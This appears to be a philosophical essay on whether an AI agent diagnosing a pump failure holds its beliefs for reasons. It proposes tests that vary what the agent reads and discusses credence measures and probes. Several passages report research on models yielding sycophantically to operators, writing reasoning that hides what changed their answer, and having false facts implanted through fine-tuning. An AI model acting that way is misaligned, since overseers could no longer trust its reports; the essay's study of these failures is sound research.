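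This suggests that believers must also take their reasons to *be* reasons. Some philosophers think doing so is enough, and they appeal to a case of Keith Lehrer's. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence of that murder. He can see that the reasoning is correct, but the crimes are so horrible that without the cards he would still think his client guilty. Lehrer believes the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge, even though it does nothing to sustain his belief. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing.

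An AI agent could easily be in the lawyer's position. Suppose the pump agent writes out a correct argument from the sensor readings to P, but would have gone back to blaming the bearing if the operator hadn't kept insisting that the seal was at fault. If a belief is based on whatever the agent takes to be a reason for it, this belief is based on the readings, but on a causal account it is based on the operator's insistence. The factory has good reason to prefer the causal account, because the next operator may insist on the wrong part.

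It also doesn't seem enough for someone to sincerely regard a consideration as their reason. In another example from the encyclopedia, a cult leader tells Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. His belief about the weather still doesn't rest on his belief in God. Ye therefore combines the two approaches. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief and does so because the believer thinks it supports the belief. We can test for this by changing what the agent thinks the alarm supports. For example, we could add to the log that technicians were testing the leak sensor at 02:10. If the agent remains just as confident of P, its view of what the alarm supports probably wasn't why the alarm affected it.

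*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes two other accounts. On the first, a dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. The second appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs. It would make an assessor's job very easy, since we could just ask the agent why it believes P, but it is much less attractive if agents often give the wrong answer.

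### Measuring the agent's credence

To run such tests we need some way of telling how strongly the agent believes P. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. We ask the model, "Is it the case that the seal failed first?" and look at how likely it is to answer in various ways. The probability of "yes" would be too low a figure, because the model might also say "yeah" or "indeed", or might avoid the question. So they add up the probabilities of all the assenting answers, as(p), and of all the dissenting answers, ds(p), and leave out everything else:

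cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose, with invented figures, that assenting answers have a total probability of 0.54, dissenting answers 0.06, and other replies 0.40. The credence is then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.90. Comparing only "yes" with "no" may be enough in practice. Hofweber and colleagues leave expressions of confidence, such as "I am quite sure", out of the calculation. They want to ask whether these expressions match the model's credence, which would be impossible if the expressions had helped determine it.

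The formula does not guarantee that the credences are coherent. If we ask the agent whether the seal did *not* fail first, we might get a credence of 0.30, which with the earlier 0.90 adds up to 1.20 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues use a result of James Joyce's to explain what is wrong with this, at least for a model that aims at truth. We can score a pair of credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one) and adding the results, so that lower scores are better. If P is true, credences of 0.90 and 0.30 score 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If P is false, they score 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30. Credences of 0.80 and 0.20 would score 0.08 and 1.28, so they are more accurate whichever part failed first. Incoherence may also mean that the agent tends to say yes to whatever it is asked, so it is sensible for an assessor to put every question both ways.

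The most serious weakness of Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which they acknowledge, is that it fails for a model that can say the opposite of what it believes. The formula measures what they call revealed belief. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that if a model has goals besides reporting the truth, such as sparing someone's feelings, the probabilities show what it is likely to say rather than what it believes. The same problem arises for the agent that has learned to agree with operators.

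The number can be misleading even when politeness doesn't affect the answer. If 98% of the probability goes to evasive replies, 1.8% to assent and 0.2% to dissent, the credence is still 0.90, although it is based on only 2% of the probability. Training can also push the figure towards 0 or 1, because a model that isn't penalised for guessing may learn to say "yes" almost every time even if P is only slightly more likely than not. Many agents also reason in writing before they answer, so the probability of "yes" straight after the question is a poor guide to their final answer. We would have to run the agent many times and count its final answers.

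### A procedure for P

These weaknesses matter less if we look at changes in the credence rather than a single figure. We can start the agent from the same state each time, ask the same questions, and change only what it has read. In the invented example from earlier, a credence of 0.20 in P was reasonable before the agent read the two alarm reports, and about 0.67 was reasonable afterwards. Suppose we write a contrary version of the log, in which the bearing overheats at 02:10 and the seal leaks at 02:40, and it is as strong evidence against P as the original was for it. An agent that reads this version instead should lower its credence from 0.20 to about 0.03. The table, whose figures are also invented, compares this with two agents that are not responding to the evidence.

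| What the agent reads | Follows the evidence | Reacts to the word "seal" | Agrees with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm reports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The alarm reports | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Contrary reports | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| An order for new seals, as long as the reports | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The alarm reports, and an operator who insists on the bearing | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
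| The alarm reports, and an operator who insists on the seal | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The contrary reports and the order for seals show that the agent reacting to the word "seal" isn't using its evidence well, because what they say makes no difference to it. The first two rows alone could suggest otherwise. Reacting to a word regardless of what the text says is the most likely form of Plantinga's problem in a language model, so the irrelevant text should resemble the real reports as closely as possible in length, vocabulary and style.

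The operator's insistence must add no evidence. An operator who was standing next to the pump is a witness, and the agent should take that operator's word into account. We could instead have the operator write, "I haven't seen the pump or the log, but I'm sure it was the bearing." The operator should also insist on the right answer in some trials and a wrong answer in others. If the operator insists only on the right answer, we can't tell an agent that gives in from one that has worked it out.

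Real agents will probably show mixed patterns. Suppose an agent's credence rises from 0.20 to 0.67 when it reads the reports, and then to 0.90 when the operator agrees with them. By McCain's standard, the belief still rests on the reports if they would sustain it when the operator is silent. Whether 0.67 is enough for belief depends on how confident one has to be to believe something, and there is no agreed answer. It may be better to say that the reports account for one part of the agent's confidence and the operator for another.

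An agent might instead move in the right direction but only to 0.35, which would mean it is responding to the reports but giving them too little weight. This mistake differs from Barry's, since a belief can rest on evidence that the believer has weighed badly. An agent that doesn't move at all may be ignoring the log, or it may have a second sufficient reason for P, such as a camera recording of water spraying from the seal. In that case, removing either reason alone makes no difference. The encyclopedia compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and another in the middle. We can find out which explanation is right by removing both reasons and putting back one at a time.

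Another condition keeps the alarm reports but discredits them, for example with the line about technicians testing the leak sensor. The agent's credence should return to roughly what it was before it read the reports. This is harder than reacting to a missing line, because the leak alarm is still in the input and the agent has to work out that it no longer supports P. We should also vary whether the agent can see its earlier reasoning. If it has already written "the seal failed first", that sentence may keep it confident even after the alarm has been discredited.

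Finally, we can check what the agent does. If the agent tells an insistent operator that the bearing failed first but still schedules an inspection of the seal, it probably hasn't changed its mind. This partly answers the worry about agents that don't say what they believe, although an agent could also schedule inspections to please people.

Hofweber and colleagues might doubt that the test measures anything. They think it is unclear what evidence is for a language model, since our own evidence comes from perceiving the world or learning from other people. They say that when someone edits or fine-tunes a model to have a new belief, the change happens *to* the model and isn't a rational response by it. That seems right about editing. But in the test, no one changes the agent's weights. The agent reads text that instruments produced and draws its own conclusion. People learn from instruments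 in much this way, so if the agent can have evidence at all, it seems the text can be evidence for it.

### What experiments have found

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) report an early experiment run under unusually strict control. They trained small language models, called Rankers, on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, roughly "comes before" and "comes after". The language has simple rules, such as that if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. Because they wrote the training texts themselves, they could ensure the texts were consistent and work out what any new evidence implied.

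The Rankers' degrees of belief were not coherent after pre-training, even when the training texts were. The researchers then had the models generate texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained them further on those texts, which made their beliefs more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, Rankers that continued to train on their own texts also updated related beliefs, in rough agreement with Bayes's theorem. Rankers without this self-training did not keep their beliefs coherent.

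Betz and Richardson wanted to show that *some* language model can be rational in this way, and one example is enough to show that. Their result doesn't tell us much about an agent that reads ordinary maintenance records, because the Rankers' language was tiny and the models took in evidence with the help of further training, whereas the pump agent's weights stay fixed while it reads.

Later work on general-purpose models is less encouraging. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, had models answer a question, receive advice from another model, and then answer again. Models were less likely to change their answer when they could see their first one. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.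 Both tendencies depart from Bayesian updating. The first is a reason to remove the pump agent's earlier working from its context in some of our runs.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged three widely used models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were improvements, but in about 15% of all cases the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Challenges that cited supposed sources were the most likely to make a model do this. This is worrying, but a citation looks like evidence, and a model that can't check it may have some reason to give it weight, so yielding to one isn't quite the same as yielding to bare insistence. Our test is therefore easier to interpret if the operator admits to knowing nothing.

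A belief can also be robust without resting on any evidence the system holds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models and tested how deeply the models believed them. They checked whether a model used the fact in related reasoning, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like things it really knew. Stating the fact in the prompt didn't work well by these standards, nor did editing the model's weights directly. Fine-tuning the model on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often worked, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. If someone had implanted P in the pump agent this way, it might resist the operator's insistence perfectly, and we would have to give it the contrary reports to tell it apart from a principled reasoner.

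This leaves the easy method of asking the agent for its reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, so in most cases the stated reasons omitted what had changed the answer.

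If beliefs rest on whatever the believer would cite in their defence, those arguments *were* the models' reasons. That seems like a good objection to the account. If the operator's hint made the pump agent settle on P, and the agent then wrote a page about the alarms, we would say that it had given the wrong explanation of its belief. (People do this too. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that leaves all our beliefs true and our reasons adequate, but makes us hold the beliefs for bad reasons and mistake which reasons those are.)

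Developers have since replaced all of these models, and we can't assume that newer ones fail at the same rates or less often. But the experiments do show which conditions are worth including in a test. A model can pass under one condition for reasons that only another condition would reveal.

### Why probes can mislead

If what an agent says is unreliable, it is tempting to read its beliefs from its activations instead. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of doing this on a model with 33 billion parameters. One was the method that broke down on negated sentences, as we saw earlier. The other, which Burns and colleagues developed, has the advantage of not needing anyone to label sentences as true or false. It trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences the numbers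 a and b, training lowers

(1 − a − b)² + min(a, b)²

where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two. The first term encourages the numbers to add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

The probes did what this formula rewards, but they sorted sentences into true and false with only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the lowest possible score. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not". In the model's last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one about 0.04.

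Perhaps a better procedure would avoid this mistake, but it still couldn't single out truth by coherence alone, since other properties are coherent too. Levinstein and Herrmann find a slightly different problem with labelled sentences. We can only label sentences whose truth we are sure of, and those tend to be easy to verify or found in textbooks. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do well in the test but might fail on P, which isn't in any textbook.

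Treating a probe's numbers as the model's credences is also a problem. Under the formula above, a pair of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.0001. Training lowers the score, so it pushes the probe towards extreme numbers, however uncertain the model is. Probes trained on labelled sentences don't have this fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes and uses when he buys shares.

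Similarly, a probe might infer from the pump agent's activations that the seal failed first, even if the agent did not use that information. This objection applies less to the probes that Mendozza and Søgaard tested, because there is evidence that the models use the directions those probes found. These results also suggest that Fleig-Goldstein is somewhat too pessimistic in holding that reading beliefs from a model's internals will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

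Even a perfect probe would show only that the agent believes P. To find out why, we would still have to vary what the agent reads. Probes are most useful as a second measurement in the same procedure. If an operator's insistence lowers the credence we calculate from the agent's answers, but a well-tested probe shows no change, the agent may be telling the operator what the operator wants to hear. If the probe's reading also falls, the agent has more likely been persuaded.

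### The space of reasons

Even if the pump agent passes every part of the test, one may object that this shows only that it responds to evidence, which is different from responding to reasons. A good thermometer would do well in a similar test. Its reading rises when we heat the room, falls when we cool it, and doesn't change when someone insists that the room is cold. Yet nobody thinks that a thermometer has reasons for its readings.

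*Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) draws on the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom to explain what else might be needed. Sellars held that to say someone knows something is to place them in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, and not just to describe a state they are in. Brandom adds that this is social. If Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon, she commits herself to giving reasons if he asks, and she entitles him to rely on her claim. He can then call off a barbecue and, if someone challenges him, refer them to Alice.

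Heinrichs and Knell think that AI systems can't undertake commitments and so don't really make claims to knowledge, and that we should treat them as very sophisticated tools. Heinrichs and Knell don't rule out that this could change, but they think that current systems can't understand themselves as standing in normative relationships with others, and that nobody knows exactly which abilities would be needed.

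Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion by way of responsibility. Their argument can be set out briefly:

1. To judge or assert something is to do something for which one is answerable to others.
2. Machines can't be held responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't judge or assert anything.

To support the second step, they say that we can hold something responsible only if it makes sense to think of it as feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that it doesn't make sense to think this way about something without an expressive face and body. They add that readers can reject this explanation and still accept the step. They compare a machine's outputs to the squawks of a parrot, in an example of Brandom's, trained to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we can from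 an instrument's reading, but the parrot doesn't understand that if something is red, it is coloured and isn't green.

Unlike this parrot, the pump agent can infer from P that the bearing was not the first part to fail, and it can withdraw P when it learns that technicians were testing the sensor. Sparrow and Flenady say that tracing such connections isn't enough if a system's grasp of them fails when it has to act, and that ChatGPT couldn't stop when a light turned red. This objection is weaker against agents that can use tools. If the pump agent shuts the pump down when it concludes that the seal is leaking, it is acting on its conclusion.

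The argument then depends on answerability alone. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's output can justify a belief only when some person vouches for it, such as an engineer with a record of sound judgment who has observed the machine over time. This seems sensible for the factory's purposes, and the test described above is one way for an engineer to earn the right to vouch for the agent. But whether other people may rely on the agent's report is a different question from whether the agent believes P because of the leak alarm, since a person can believe something for a good reason without telling anyone.

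One could reply that believing already involves a commitment, even if one says nothing. Fleig-Goldstein takes up Akeel Bilgrami's view that a commitment is more than a disposition, because someone committed to a norm must be prepared to accept criticism for falling short of it and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein thinks we can test a machine for this by looking for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep performing as well as possible by changing strategy when one's limitations change. For example, we could give the pump agent room for only a tenth of the log. An agent committed to finding out what failed would look for the most informative entries, while one with a fixed routine might read the first forty and stop. If we pointed out that it had counted a copied summary as independent evidence, we would want it to look for other copies, and not just apologise. It is debatable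 whether passing such tests amounts to having a commitment. If it does, a system could be answerable in the relevant sense without having a face.

### Animals and young children

The more direct reply is that many believers aren't answerable for their beliefs. A toddler hears the lid of the biscuit tin and runs to the kitchen. The sound seems to be her reason for believing that there are biscuits, but she can't justify this belief to anyone, and nobody would hold her responsible if the tin were empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same objection to accounts on which we must believe that our reasons are good ones. Young children may lack the concept of evidence that this requires, yet they seem able to have reasons for what they believe.

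The example of toddlers would not persuade Brandom. Sparrow and Flenady mention his example of a two-year-old who comes into a room and announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't understand what she is saying, since she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run. But she doesn't believe it either. The toddler who runs to the kitchen does act on her belief, so Brandom's example gives us no reason to deny that she has one.

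Heinrichs and Knell discuss a dog that barks when a stranger approaches the house. They say we might well describe the dog as knowing that someone is coming, and decide to lock the door on that basis, although the dog can't give reasons and we wouldn't hold it accountable for a false alarm. They place higher animals in a "borderland" of the space of reasons. If there is a borderland, then responding to reasons is not all or nothing, and we can ask whether some AI systems belong there too. Heinrichs and Knell do point out that animals, unlike AI systems, have sensations as we do and so aren't mere tools. That difference matters a great deal to how we should treat a dog, but it is less clear that it matters to whether the dog believes someone is coming because of what it heard.

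Anyone who holds that animals and children believe things for reasons still has to say how they differ from thermometers. *Epistemic Reasons II* argues that one can *treat* something as a reason without having the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey. Someone believes Q for the reason that P if they treat considerations like P as reasons for beliefs like Q, and if this is why believing P leads them to believe Q. A thermometer responds to only one kind of change, and in only one way. It doesn't discount its reading after standing in the sun, whereas a dog can learn that the postman's footsteps are no reason to bark.

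Some philosophers will say this is still not enough. Paul Boghossian thinks that in a real inference we take our premises to support our conclusion, and that one thought regularly causing another doesn't amount to this. John Broome says that when we follow a rule in reasoning, the rule guides us and doesn't merely cause our behaviour, "as a program does to a computer". But it is hard to explain guidance without presupposing inference. If being guided by a rule means understanding what it requires, seeing that it applies, and concluding that we should follow it, then making one inference requires making another first. *Epistemic Reasons II* suggests that to infer is to exercise a competence, meaning an ability to get things right according to some rule, which someone can have even when they make a mistake. On this view a competence is more than a disposition, but it can't be analysed further.

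Broome's comparison fits an ordinary program, in which a programmer has written each rule. It less clearly fits a language model, since nobody wrote a rule telling the pump agent what to conclude from two alarms. Tests can partly settle whether the agent has a competence or just a collection of narrow habits. If its credence still followed the evidence when it met new parts, contrary reports and discredited sensors, we would have roughly the kind of evidence of competence that we rely on with animals and small children. If its credence followed the evidence only for pumps whose records resembled those in its training data, the agent would be closer to Brandom's parrot.
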